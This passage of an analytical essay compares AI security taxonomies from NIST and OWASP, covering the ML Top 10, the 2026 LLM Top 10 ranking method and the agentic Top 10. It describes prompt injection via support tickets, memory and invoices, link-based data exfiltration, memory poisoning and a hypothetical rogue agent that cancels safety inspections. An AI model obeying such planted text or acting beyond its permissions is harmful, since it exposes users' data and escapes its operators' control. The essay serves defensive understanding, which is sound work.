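Vassilev and colleagues wrote the taxonomy for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. Machine learning researchers and security staff often use different words for the same thing, so they wanted to establish a common language for later standards and practice guides. The guidance is voluntary.

In his slides, Vassilev described more ambitious uses, calling the document a foundational standard and saying he expected the index to help companies build products that check compliance. Such a product would turn each identifier into a checklist item. Like OWASP's first Top Ten, the taxonomy is poorly suited to that role because it was not meant to be exhaustive.

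### What defences can achieve

For each class of attack, the taxonomy describes defences and their weaknesses. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later designed attacks that defeated 13 other defences against evasion. Results from different papers are also hard to compare, because researchers use different assumptions and tests.

Vassilev and colleagues found that three defences against evasion had proved resilient. The first is adversarial training, the bank's option in the earlier example. The second, randomised smoothing, runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. For only some inputs, this can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the result. The third, formal verification, proves mathematically that a network resists such changes, but it is too slow for large models.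 All three take extra computation, and adversarial training and randomised smoothing usually reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Proofs can also give less protection than they seem to. Differential privacy adds random noise to a calculation so that its results reveal little about any one person. In the original definition, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether that person was in the data. The 2020 US Census used ε = 19.61, which under this definition would allow a factor of about 330 million. The real leakage may be far smaller, since the formula covers the worst case, but it is hard to measure. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent model extraction, because it protects the training data and not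 the model.

NIST cites a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer does not remove the prompt. Testing before release is still worthwhile, because it can make a successful attack too difficult or expensive for many attackers.

### Accuracy, robustness and fairness

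A system built only for accuracy tends to do worse under attack and to treat groups of people less equally. One built to resist attacks may lose both accuracy and fairness. Vassilev and colleagues wrote that it "may not be possible" to maximise all these qualities at once, but in his slides Vassilev called it impossible.

NIST recommends comparing models on several qualities together. Suppose model A is right on 95% of ordinary inputs and 40% of inputs under attack, while model B scores 90% and 60%. Neither is better on both measures, so the choice depends on the use. A photo-sorting app might use A, while a border checkpoint might use B. If model C scores 88% and 55%, these measures give no reason to choose it, because B beats it on both. Models such as A and B, which no alternative beats on every measure, form what economists call the Pareto front.

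Fairness is a third measure. If most of model B's extra errors affected travellers with darker skin, the checkpoint might have to reject it despite its robustness. The taxonomy leaves this decision to each organisation.

### No ranking, frequencies or required controls

Vassilev and colleagues write that they "deliberately" left aside how organisations should make decisions in light of these attacks and the limits of defences. The order of the index is not a ranking. The document has no estimates of how often each attack happens, and it describes controls without requiring any. NIST covers controls in other documents, including overlays for its general catalogue of security controls.

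There are good reasons for the taxonomy not to rank attacks or require specific controls. No single ranking could suit both the bank and the skin-disease model. The research literature is also a poor guide to how often attacks occur. A ranking of evasion methods by number of papers would probably have put optimisation first, which the attackers behind the phishing pages did not use. A standard that required one of the 13 broken defences would have forced companies to use a method that doesn't work. A ranking would also need frequent revision, which is a problem for a shared vocabulary that needs to stay stable.

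The main argument against leaving the attacks unranked is that it gives a small security team very little help in setting priorities. Energy-latency attacks and prompt injection have the same standing in the index, so a team with money for one project can't tell from it which to address. The taxonomy also already includes some judgements about likelihood. NIST had to decide which attacks were currently effective before including them, and the document describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind and poisoning as difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. Without an explicit ranking, readers may infer one from the number of pages on each attack, which mostly reflects how much researchers have published about it.

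The NIST report could have helped such readers without ranking the classes of attack, by noting whether anyone had used each one outside research. Its sections on evasion and poisoning do describe real cases, including more than 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me's identity checks in the second half of 2020, some with masks or deepfakes. Its sections on privacy attacks and generative AI have no comparable accounts, and most of their examples are demonstrations by researchers.

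## The OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10

The OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 ranks ten attacks, whereas NIST does not rank the attacks it lists. Sagar Bhure and Shain Singh contributed the first version, and OWASP invites contributions from anyone who follows the project's code of conduct. The 2023 list is still a draft, version 0.3, and its lead authors are Bhure, Singh and Rob van der Veer. The project has incubator status, which OWASP gives to projects at an early stage. The list is intended for developers, engineers who run machine learning systems, and application security specialists.

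OWASP had tried to compile such a list before. Talal Albacha led a project called Top 5 Machine Learning Risks, which the team introduced in a webinar in September 2017. OWASP planned to publish a new edition every year, after community comments on a draft and a check at a security conference. The team met in February and March 2018, but the project's archived page has no list to download, and its news section ends with an empty heading for June 2018.

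### The ten entries

Each of the ten entries in OWASP's draft has a description, a list of controls, a table of risk factors and one or two hypothetical attacks. The space for references at the end of each entry is empty. Some of the entries' names, such as "transfer learning attack" and "output integrity", resemble those in a top ten that the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning published in 2020.

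Input manipulation (ML01) is a broad name for evasion. An earlier version of the list called it "Adversarial Attack", as does Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023). In one scenario, an attacker makes small changes to a picture of a cat so that a model labels it a dog. In another, an attacker gets past an intrusion detector by encrypting network traffic or sending it through a proxy. The controls are adversarial training, models designed to resist manipulation, and checks that reject unusual inputs. These checks work better against crude attacks than against subtle ones like the altered cat picture, which looks almost normal.

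Data poisoning (ML02) has the longest list of controls. For example, an attacker might put mislabelled spam into a filter's training data by breaking into the storage system or bribing the people who label the messages. OWASP recommends restricting access to the data, using several labellers, watching for sudden changes and testing the model on separate data. Developers can also train several models on different parts of the data and combine their answers, so that the attacker has to corrupt more than one. Checking labels would not have stopped the attacks on SpamBayes, because the labels on those messages were correct.

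In the main scenario for model inversion (ML03), an attacker trains a face recognition model and uses it to recover people's names and addresses from the outputs of a company's model. The controls include limiting access, checking inputs, logging queries and retraining regularly so that leaked information goes out of date. OWASP also suggests explaining the model's predictions, but this could give the attacker more information. In a second scenario, an advertiser trains its own bot detector to learn how to make its bots look human to an advertising platform. This is evasion with a substitute model and would fit better under ML01.

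The description of membership inference (ML04) doesn't match its name. OWASP defines it as manipulating training data so that the model exposes sensitive information, which is closer to the causative privacy attack in the Berkeley taxonomy. Its example scenario fits the name better because the attacker queries a model to find out whether a particular person's record was in a financial dataset. Useful controls include differential privacy and regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting individual examples too closely. OWASP also recommends shuffling the training data, but this changes only the order of the records.

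Model theft (ML05) means obtaining a model's parameters. In OWASP's scenario, someone working for a competitor disassembles the program containing the model, or obtains its training data and algorithm, and builds a copy. OWASP recommends encryption, two-factor authentication, legal protection, monitoring, and watermarking to help trace stolen copies. Neither the description nor the scenario covers model extraction through queries, although monitoring might detect it.

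In a supply chain attack (ML06), an attacker replaces or modifies software, a model or data that the victim gets from elsewhere. In the OWASP scenario, the attacker adds malicious code to a popular package such as NumPy and uploads the altered version to a public repository, and the victim installs it. The controls are largely those for any software project, such as checking digital signatures, reviewing code and keeping packages up to date.

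ML07 concerns transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one task as the starting point for another. For example, an attacker trains a model on manipulated pictures of faces and transfers what it has learned to a security firm's identity check, which then accepts the attacker as a legitimate user. OWASP recommends trusted training data, separate environments for training and deployment, differential privacy and regular audits. It does not list testing a reused model before deployment, which is a more obvious precaution.

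In model skewing (ML08), an attacker changes the distribution of the training data. For example, if a lender's model learns from feedback on past decisions, a loan applicant could add fake feedback showing that high-risk applicants were successful. After retraining, the model is more likely to approve the applicant. The lender can restrict access to the feedback system, verify feedback with digital signatures, and compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes.

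An output integrity attack (ML09) changes a model's output and can do so without altering the model. In OWASP's scenario, an attacker alters the diagnoses a hospital's model produces, and patients receive the wrong treatment. The controls are ordinary security measures, including signed results, encrypted connections and logs that reveal tampering.

The last entry, model poisoning (ML10), covers attacks that manipulate a model's parameters. For example, an attacker could make a bank's cheque-reading model read a handwritten "5" as "2" by altering the training images or editing the parameters directly. OWASP recommends regularisation, robust model design and cryptographic protection of the parameters. Regularisation takes effect during training, so it would not stop someone from editing the parameters afterwards.

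### What the scores measure

The risk-factor tables give each entry five scores, and the highest score in the draft is 5. Three scores rate how easily an attacker can exploit the weakness: one in general, one for machine learning applications and one for machine learning operations. The other two are a detectability score and a score labelled "Technical" under the heading "Impact".

| Entry | Exploitability | Application | Operations | Detectability | Technical |
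|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML01 Input manipulation | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| ML02 Data poisoning | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| ML03 Model inversion | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| ML04 Membership inference | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| ML05 Model theft | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| ML06 Supply chain | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| ML07 Transfer learning | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| ML08 Model skewing | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| ML09 Output integrity | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
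| ML10 Model poisoning | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

These scores do not explain the order of the list. Data poisoning, in second place, has 3 for exploitability and 4 for the technical score. Model skewing, in eighth place, has 5 for both, and the other three scores are the same for both risks. If higher numbers mean more risk, no sensible way of combining the scores ranks data poisoning above model skewing. Multiplying exploitability by the technical score gives 25 for model skewing and 12 for data poisoning, the lowest result of the ten.

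The technical score may measure how hard an attack is to carry out, not its impact. OWASP labels a 5 "Difficult" and explains, for input manipulation, that the attack requires knowledge of deep learning. If the score does measure difficulty, data poisoning can rank above model skewing, but other entries are out of place. Output integrity has the same detectability as model theft, is easier to exploit and takes less technical skill, yet it ranks four places lower. The tables would also have no number for the damage an attack causes.

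OWASP warns under every table that the scores are "only a sample" for the scenario and that the actual risk depends on the system, so it would be unfair to fault the scores for not matching the ranking. But the draft gives no other explanation for the order. Neither the draft nor the project's front page on GitHub mentions a vote, a survey or incident data behind it, and the tables do not estimate how often attackers try each method. The order probably reflects the list writers' judgement. By contrast, Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that OWASP's latest list for language models gave a practitioner vote 75% of the weight and incident data the rest.

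### Overlapping entries

The list does badly on overlap, one of the four tests for a classification. Model skewing is a kind of data poisoning, because changing the distribution of the training data means changing the data. Model poisoning is defined separately, but in its cheque scenario the attacker can alter training images, which is also data poisoning. Transfer learning is a way of building models, while most other entries name something an attacker does.

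Suppose a clinic downloads a model for reading X-rays and trains it further on its own images. An attacker has already put a backdoor in the model by adding images to the original training data. One analyst might classify the case as data poisoning because of those added images, another as a supply chain attack because the clinic got the model from outside, and a third as a transfer learning attack because the clinic trained the model further. All three fit OWASP's descriptions, so the list also fails the test of repeatability.

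OWASP's statement of scope includes situations with no attacker, such as poor security habits in daily operations, but all ten entries describe attacks. The list also omits the energy-latency attacks in NIST's index.

The overlaps are easier to defend in an awareness document, because repetition can help readers when the remedies differ. An earlier version of the project's front page gave its aim as "a standard awareness document", though OWASP later changed this to an overview of the top ten security issues. A lender that reads only about data poisoning might protect its original dataset and forget the feedback that enters the model every month. The entry on skewing covers that feedback and recommends checking that it is genuine. A company with clean training data still needs to protect the finished model file, and different staff may be responsible for each.

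This defence works better for some entries than for others. The entries for data poisoning and model skewing share several controls, including access restrictions, data validation and anomaly detection, but the one for skewing also includes the checks on feedback. Transfer learning is harder to justify as a separate entry, because its most relevant advice is to use trusted data, and the supply chain entry already covers models from outside.

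### Flaws in the surrounding software

Ayala and Garcia (2025) concluded that the flaws reported in AI software do not match what expert lists like OWASP's would lead people to expect. For *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, they collected 6,427 reports from huntr, a programme that pays people to find and fix flaws in open-source software, covering projects with and without AI. In the AI projects, the most common type was path traversal (11.3% of vulnerabilities), which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. Improper access control (7.6%) and denial of service (5.9%) came next.

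Their results are preliminary. People who look for flaws in public code are unlikely to report a poisoned dataset inside a bank, so the figures don't show that poisoning is rare. Still, they show that a team working only from OWASP's ten entries could miss common flaws in the software around a model. OWASP addresses some of these flaws indirectly, since several entries name weak access controls as the underlying problem.

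### Whether OWASP still maintains the list

In July 2026, OWASP's page for the list still described it as a draft under frequent modification, but the available records show little sign of frequent changes. In a copy of the project's wiki from OWASP (2023), the latest edit was on 24 August. Ecosyste.ms' *OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 Project*, an entry in a directory of open-source code, shows changes to the project's files in about mid-2024 and 49 open issues. By June 2025, the directory had not refreshed this entry for about a year, so later work may be missing from it.

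OWASP has not withdrawn the list. Its project directory included the list in April 2026, and OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security References* still pointed to it in August. However, the summary of AI projects in OWASP's October overview does not name it, and gives most prominence to two flagship projects, the GenAI Security Project and the AI Exchange, a guide to threats and controls that van der Veer founded in 2022. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Exchange Charter* includes the Machine Learning Top 10 among the efforts that the Exchange's material should support. OWASP's work on predictive models may have moved to the Exchange, though OWASP has not announced that the Exchange replaces the list. The list is best treated as an unfinished draft from 2023 that remains online.

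Other organisations still refer to the list. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, includes a page called *OWASP ML Security Top 10* in its AI governance framework. The page links to four of the entries: data poisoning, supply chain, transfer learning and output integrity. FINOS calls ML06 "ML Supply Chain Attacks", but the name in draft 0.3 is "AI Supply Chain Attacks". Because names vary between versions, citations should include the version of the list as well as the entry number.

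## The OWASP lists for language-model applications and agents

The machine learning list has remained a draft, but OWASP has published three editions of a separate list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, since 2023. It covers software built on large language models (LLMs), such as customer-service chatbots and assistants that search a company's documents. For the third edition, in August 2026, OWASP checked practitioners' votes against incident records for the first time. A companion list from December 2025 covers agents.

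### Three editions

Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when volunteers compiled the first edition. The volunteers wrote up 43 candidate threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. The ten, in order, were prompt injection, insecure output handling, training data poisoning, model denial of service, supply chain vulnerabilities, sensitive information disclosure, insecure plugin design, excessive agency, overreliance and model theft.

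The second edition has 2025 in its title, but its cover is dated 18 November 2024. Strategize Your Career's *AI Security*, a newsletter article for software engineers, lists system prompt leakage, vector and embedding weaknesses, and misinformation as the new entries. Misinformation was only partly new, because it replaced the entry on overreliance, which concerned people who trust false answers. Model denial of service became unbounded consumption, which also covers model extraction. Insecure plugin design is no longer a separate entry.

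Wilson and Rock Lambros led the work on the 2026 edition, according to Cyber Security News. Its release date is unclear. OWASP's download page gives 3 August, and the cover at first gave 4 August. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a guide on a Taiwanese technology site, found on 12 August that OWASP had replaced the date in the document with "to be determined". That day, OWASP's main project page still presented the 2025 list as the latest, so people looking for the current list could easily have used the old one.

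| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | None |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | None |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Up 3 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Down 1 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Down 1 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Up 4 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Up 2 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | Down 1 |
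| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Down 1 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Down 5 |

The summary of ranks in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells security testing software, shows that unbounded consumption rose four places on the list and excessive agency rose three. The post wrongly calls excessive agency's climb the biggest.

A risk can fall in rank without becoming smaller. Three entries climbed the list of ten, so others had to fall. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, said that output handling dropped because everything above it had become more urgent. The ranks are consistent with his account, but also with output handling having become safer.

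### What the ten entries cover

The list mixes attacks, weaknesses and harms. Eric describes a three-ring diagram in which OWASP acknowledges this. The outer ring contains ways into a system, the middle ring contains amplifiers that make an attack worse, and the centre contains harmful results.

Three entries, prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning, mainly cover how attackers get into a system. Prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images or audio, and instructions that an assistant saves to its long-term memory, where they can affect every later session. It also includes text planted in a channel that staff trust but outsiders can write to, such as support tickets. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, quotes the OWASP passage on this attack, in which the user's model acts on the planted text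 with the user's permissions and can then copy private code or a database that the attacker could not reach directly. The supply chain entry covers models, datasets and adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour) from outside suppliers. The poisoning entry now also covers attacks on fine-tuning.

The middle ring has four entries.

- Excessive agency means that a model has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires.
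- Hidden context exposure covers everything in the prompt that users are not supposed to see, including tool descriptions and internal policies. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover all of it, and therefore to keep passwords out of it.
- Vector and embedding weaknesses affect the search step that finds documents for a model. The software turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the numbers closest to those of the question. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, warns that if several customers share such a database, one may be able to infer what is in another's documents.
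- Improper output handling means passing a model's output to other software without checking it. One new example is a program that automatically fetches any link in the output. An attacker can make the model write a link with stolen data in the address, and the program then delivers the data.

The remaining entries (sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation) mainly describe harm. OWASP used to treat unbounded consumption largely as denial of service but now emphasises cost, because an attacker can spend almost nothing and leave the victim with a large bill. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can trigger dozens or hundreds of operations. A user limited to 100 requests a day can still cause 20,000 operations if each request triggers 200. OWASP therefore recommends spending caps as well as limits on requests.

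One event can easily fall under several entries. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a support ticket. The company's assistant reads the ticket, uses an employee's access to open the customer database, and sends the addresses to the attacker. The attacker got in by prompt injection, excessive agency made the theft possible, and the result was sensitive information disclosure. These overlaps became a practical problem in 2026, when OWASP began sorting incident records by entry.

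The mitigations overlap too. Eric reviewed them and found that six of the ten entries rely mainly on the same three principles: giving the model as little access as possible, checking permissions outside the model, and checking its output before using it. A team that follows these principles has therefore started on most of the list, whatever the order of the entries.

OWASP has also moved its references to other schemes into one appendix, which maps the ten entries to nine frameworks. According to Invicti, these include MITRE ATLAS, two NIST documents and OWASP's own agentic list. They do not include NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, so a company that logs incidents by NISTAML identifier has to map those identifiers to the OWASP entries itself.

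### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

OWASP relied on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners for earlier editions. In 2026 it gave their vote three quarters of the weight and incident data one quarter. The project leads favoured the vote because they regard the list as a consensus product and did not want one noisy year of data to overturn it.

Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that read each record and sorted it into a category. Of these records, 6,639 had enough detail to be sorted, and the other 1,075, about 14%, were left out.

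"Incident" here covers both software flaws listed in vulnerability databases, including flaws that nobody has exploited, and events listed in a harm database because they hurt someone, including accidents with no attacker. The mix of records affects the ranking. More vulnerability records would favour entries such as improper output handling, where there is a specific piece of code to report, while more harm records would favour misinformation.

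OWASP's announcements do not give the size of each share. Its download page mentions only "thousands of real-world AI security incidents" (OWASP, 2026), and its press release of 2 September is no more specific (OWASP, 2026). Neither names the databases or explains how the classifiers worked, how often they made mistakes, or whether they could give one record several labels. Help Net Security, Invicti and ReversingLabs do not report these details either, and Invicti does not mention the harm database.

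The error rate matters most for rare risks. Suppose only 50 of the 6,639 records concerned a certain risk. If the classifiers wrongly gave that label to 1% of the other 6,589, they would add about 66 false cases and more than double the count. They could also miss most of the 50 and still have high overall accuracy. A published comparison with human labels would show whether either problem was serious.

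### Prompt injection and the "defense effect"

Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would have missed the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP attributes the difference to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to block injections, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

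Suppose attackers attempt 1,000 prompt injections and defences stop 99% of them, while attackers try another method 50 times and defences stop 40%. The public record would contain 10 successful injections and 30 successes for the other method. A ranking by incidents would put the other method first, even though attackers try injection 20 times as often and would succeed with it far more often without defences.

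Invicti states as fact that low counts mean the defences are working, but the counts would also be low if few attackers had tried or if people had recorded injections under other headings.

Some evidence supports the last possibility. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* draws on 295 security advisories (public notices of software flaws) that were published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026 and mentioned components related to language models. The researchers labelled 100 of them by hand using OWASP's 2025 list. Most of the flaws fitted existing categories of coding error, while prompt injection and supply chain risks were underrepresented.

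The format of an advisory may explain part of this. Suppose an attacker uses a prompt to make a model write harmful code, and the application runs it. The maintainers stop the application from running whatever the model writes, and they file the flaw as a code execution bug. The advisory is accurate, but a person or program that sorts it later may not see that the attack began with a prompt. The study covers only open-source software and did not measure how much effort went into defence, so it does not rule out OWASP's explanation.

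Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If so, better models are unlikely to explain the low count. The defence effect could still explain it if most of the protection comes from the surrounding software. For example, an injection might fool a company's assistant completely but do no damage because the assistant can only read public documents, and nobody would report that to a database of harms.

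Heavy spending on defence does not always keep a risk out of the incident record. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of personal data, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks high on both votes and incidents. OWASP would need to explain why defence keeps prompt injection out of the record but not these leaks. One possible reason is that many laws require companies to report leaks of personal data, while few would require them to report a prompt injection that leaked nothing.

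Several kinds of evidence could test the explanation.

- Logs of blocked attempts. If defences keep the count low, companies that run chatbots should see many attempts and few successes. Few attempts would mean that attackers are not very interested.
- Comparisons between similar applications with strong and weak defences. Successful injections should be much more common in the weakly defended ones.
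- Injections hidden in images and audio. Invicti describes this route as mostly undefended, so a larger share of attempts should succeed there.
- A second reading of records filed under other entries. If many of those incidents began with an injection, the low count is partly a labelling problem.

The last test would probably be the easiest, because OWASP already has the records. Two people could independently read a random sample of 300 and note how each attack began. If 30 of the 300 began with an injection, about 660 of the 6,639 classified records probably did too. OWASP's announcements don't mention such a test, so the defence effect is still a plausible guess.

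### Why misinformation rose

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top on incidents, and it moved up from ninth place to seventh. Invicti calls the gap between its vote and incident rankings the widest in the list.

OWASP attributes this to voters underestimating the harm a wrong answer can now do. A person who reads a false statement in a chat window may notice the mistake, but other software can act on a model's false answer before anyone sees it. Invicti gives the example of a code-review assistant that files an urgent report about a serious security flaw that does not exist. An engineer then spends three hours looking for it.

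That example involved no attacker, which suggests another explanation. People who work in security may vote mainly on what an attacker could do, while a harm database also includes plain errors. If so, the gap reflects a difference in scope rather than a misjudgment of the danger, and more data would not close it. OWASP would have to decide whether a security list should include accidental errors, as the current entry does.

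OWASP could use its own records to test the two explanations. If most of the misinformation cases involve software that acted on a false answer, they support OWASP's account. If most involve a person who believed a chatbot, the danger is closer to the old entry on overreliance, and the growth of agents does not explain the high count. OWASP could also check how many cases involved an attacker.

Invicti considers the rise of two places "probably still conservative". Whether it is depends on how much harm each case did. In a simple tally, a case that wasted three hours counts as much as the theft of a customer database, and OWASP's announcements do not mention adjusting for severity.

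### Why average ranks do not give OWASP's order

The two weights don't explain how prompt injection stayed in first place. The simplest way to combine the vote and the incidents would be to average the ranks:

combined rank = 0.75 × vote rank + 0.25 × incident rank

Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but missed the top ten on incidents, so its incident rank was 11 at best, and OWASP must have sorted the records into more than ten categories. With weights of 0.75 for the vote and 0.25 for incidents, an incident rank of 11 gives a combined rank of 3.5, and an incident rank of 12 gives 3.75.

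Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If it ranked second on both, its combined rank is 2.0, and it should have placed first. If excessive agency also ranked third on both, its combined rank is 3.0, and prompt injection should have dropped to third.

Under this formula, prompt injection could keep first place only if the risk that came second in the vote ranked ninth or lower on incidents. If that risk ranked eighth, its combined rank would be 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5, which would tie with prompt injection's best possible result. A rank that low is hard to reconcile with what OWASP and Invicti report about sensitive information disclosure, so OWASP probably did not average ranks.

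A formula based on scores could produce the published order because it would account for the size of each lead. In an invented example, each risk gets a score from 0 to 100 for votes and another for incidents.

| Entry | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95 | 5 | 72.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 65 | 70 | 66.25 |

Prompt injection ranks first here despite its very low incident score. With these weights, it stays ahead as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit on incidents. In the table, the deficit is 65 points, so the lead must be more than about 22, and it is 30. If sensitive information disclosure had scored 75 in the vote, the lead would have been 20 and prompt injection would have come second. The ranking therefore depends on how OWASP turned votes and incident counts into scores, as well as on the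 weights.

The project leads may also have adjusted the order by hand. Invicti writes that the defence effect is the main reason prompt injection kept first place, which suggests that somebody made a judgement after seeing the data. But ReversingLabs reports that the balance between vote and incidents determined every final rank, which would rule out such a judgement. ReversingLabs and Help Net Security both say that a quarter of the weight was enough to move an entry by a "tier", but neither explains what a tier is.

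OWASP's announcements do not include the formula, and the press coverage gives only the weights. To check the ranking, an outsider would need the vote totals, the number of records in each category and the rule for combining them. A company could also use those figures to recalculate the ranking with different weights. If prompt injection still came first with equal weights, its position would depend much less on whether the defence effect is real.

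### Planning for a model that attackers can fool

OWASP's main advice in 2026 is to design the system around a model so that a fooled model can't do serious damage, rather than try to build a model that nobody can fool. Vassilev and colleagues gave similar advice about indirect prompt injection. The advice was a change of approach for OWASP. Wilson told ReversingLabs that when the list first appeared, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid with enough care.

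The comparison fails because SQL injection has a reliable remedy. A developer can send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo pointed out to ReversingLabs that language models have no equivalent.

Permissions are easier to control than a model's responses, which may differ for the same request on different days. A database can block access to a record every time. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, said he would therefore spend less on protecting a model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach. In the support-ticket attack, an assistant with access only to the record of the customer who sent the ticket could not have leaked other customers' addresses.

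Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the high rank of excessive agency. He argues that a system needs enough freedom to act if it is to find and repair its own security flaws, so restricting it could make it less secure. This is a reasonable objection to restricting every agent in the same way, but it is weaker against OWASP's entry, which concerns functions, permissions and autonomy beyond what the job requires. For example, an agent that repairs code needs permission to change it but probably doesn't need access to the payroll.

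His other objection is harder to answer. Reviewers can inspect ordinary software before release, but an agent decides what to do as it runs, so nobody can approve all of its behaviour in advance. Maccherone recommends systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. Detection can work alongside fixed permissions and is especially useful when an agent does harm within them, but it comes too late for irreversible actions, such as publishing private data.

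### The boundary between a component and an actor

The LLM Top 10 covers a model used as a component of an application. OWASP says the Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers the risk when a model becomes an actor, which means it has tools it can call, memory that lasts between sessions, and effects on other systems.

A shop's chatbot is a component if it only answers questions from the product catalogue, and an actor if it can issue refunds, remember each customer and send orders to the warehouse. A chatbot that has a web search tool but keeps no memory between conversations is harder to classify, because OWASP lists the three features together without specifying whether one is enough.

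The LLM list also covers some agent risks. Excessive agency, now third, mainly concerns models that use tools, and OWASP links it and unbounded consumption to the agentic list. NTTデータ先端技術 notes in its column that the excessive agency entry gained little new text in 2026, and concludes that an expected risk was now appearing in practice. The prompt injection entry gained more material about agents. A team that builds even a simple agent should probably read both lists, and OWASP says that neither is complete without the other.

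### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP published the agentic list in December 2025, although its title gives the year 2026. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed, and OWASP describes the list as peer-reviewed. The team had published a longer catalogue of threats to agents in February 2025. OWASP first weighed votes against incidents eight months after the agentic list came out, so it has not checked that list's order in the same way.

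The examples in the table are hypothetical. They all concern a purchasing agent that reads suppliers' emails, compares prices, places orders and pays invoices.

| Entry | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve | Hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to favour one supplier |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | The agent cancels 400 orders with a tool meant for correcting one |
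| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits the agent's credentials or the trust other systems place in it | A trainee gets the agent to approve a payment with the finance director's access |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, model or other agent from outside is malicious or compromised | A downloaded currency converter also copies bank details |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent runs harmful code | A supplier's spreadsheet leads the agent to write and run a script that deletes files |
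| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | An attacker corrupts information that the agent stores and uses later | The agent saves a false note that a supplier needs no further checks |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, changes or reads messages between agents | A forged message from the stock agent reports a shortage |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and systems | A wrong stock figure leads other agents to order, pay for and ship unwanted goods |
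| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A person trusts the agent too much and approves something harmful | A manager approves a fraudulent invoice because the agent's explanation is convincing |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose and acts harmfully | The agent cancels safety inspections in order to reduce costs |

Several of these entries are closely related to entries on the LLM list. Goal hijack often begins with prompt injection, tool misuse often results from excessive agency, and both lists have a supply chain entry. Insecure inter-agent communication and cascading failures depend most on having several agents. They have no close counterpart on the LLM list, because a single model that answers questions does not interact with other agents.

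The categories in the agentic list also overlap. Suppose hidden text in an invoice causes the purchasing agent to save a false note about a supplier. A week later, the agent relies on the note and pays the supplier for goods that never arrive. An analyst could file the case under goal hijack because of the hidden text, memory poisoning because of the note, or tool misuse because of the payment. If OWASP applies its new method to the next agentic list, it will need a rule for such cases before it can count them. Recording each step would be more informative than assigning a single label. The records would show, for example, whether attackers usually needed the agent's memory to succeed, and therefore whether checks on stored notes would have stopped them.

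The December 2025 list is probably still current, since OWASP's September 2026 press release refers to it without mentioning a new edition. In June 2026, OWASP also released a framework that organisations can use to judge how well they govern their agents. By July, it was offering a round-up of attacks from 1 January to 11 April 2026 and a crosswalk between the list and AIUC-1, a set of requirements for AI agents. In September, it announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard, which is intended to help organisations enforce limits on agents while they run.

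## MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacker techniques

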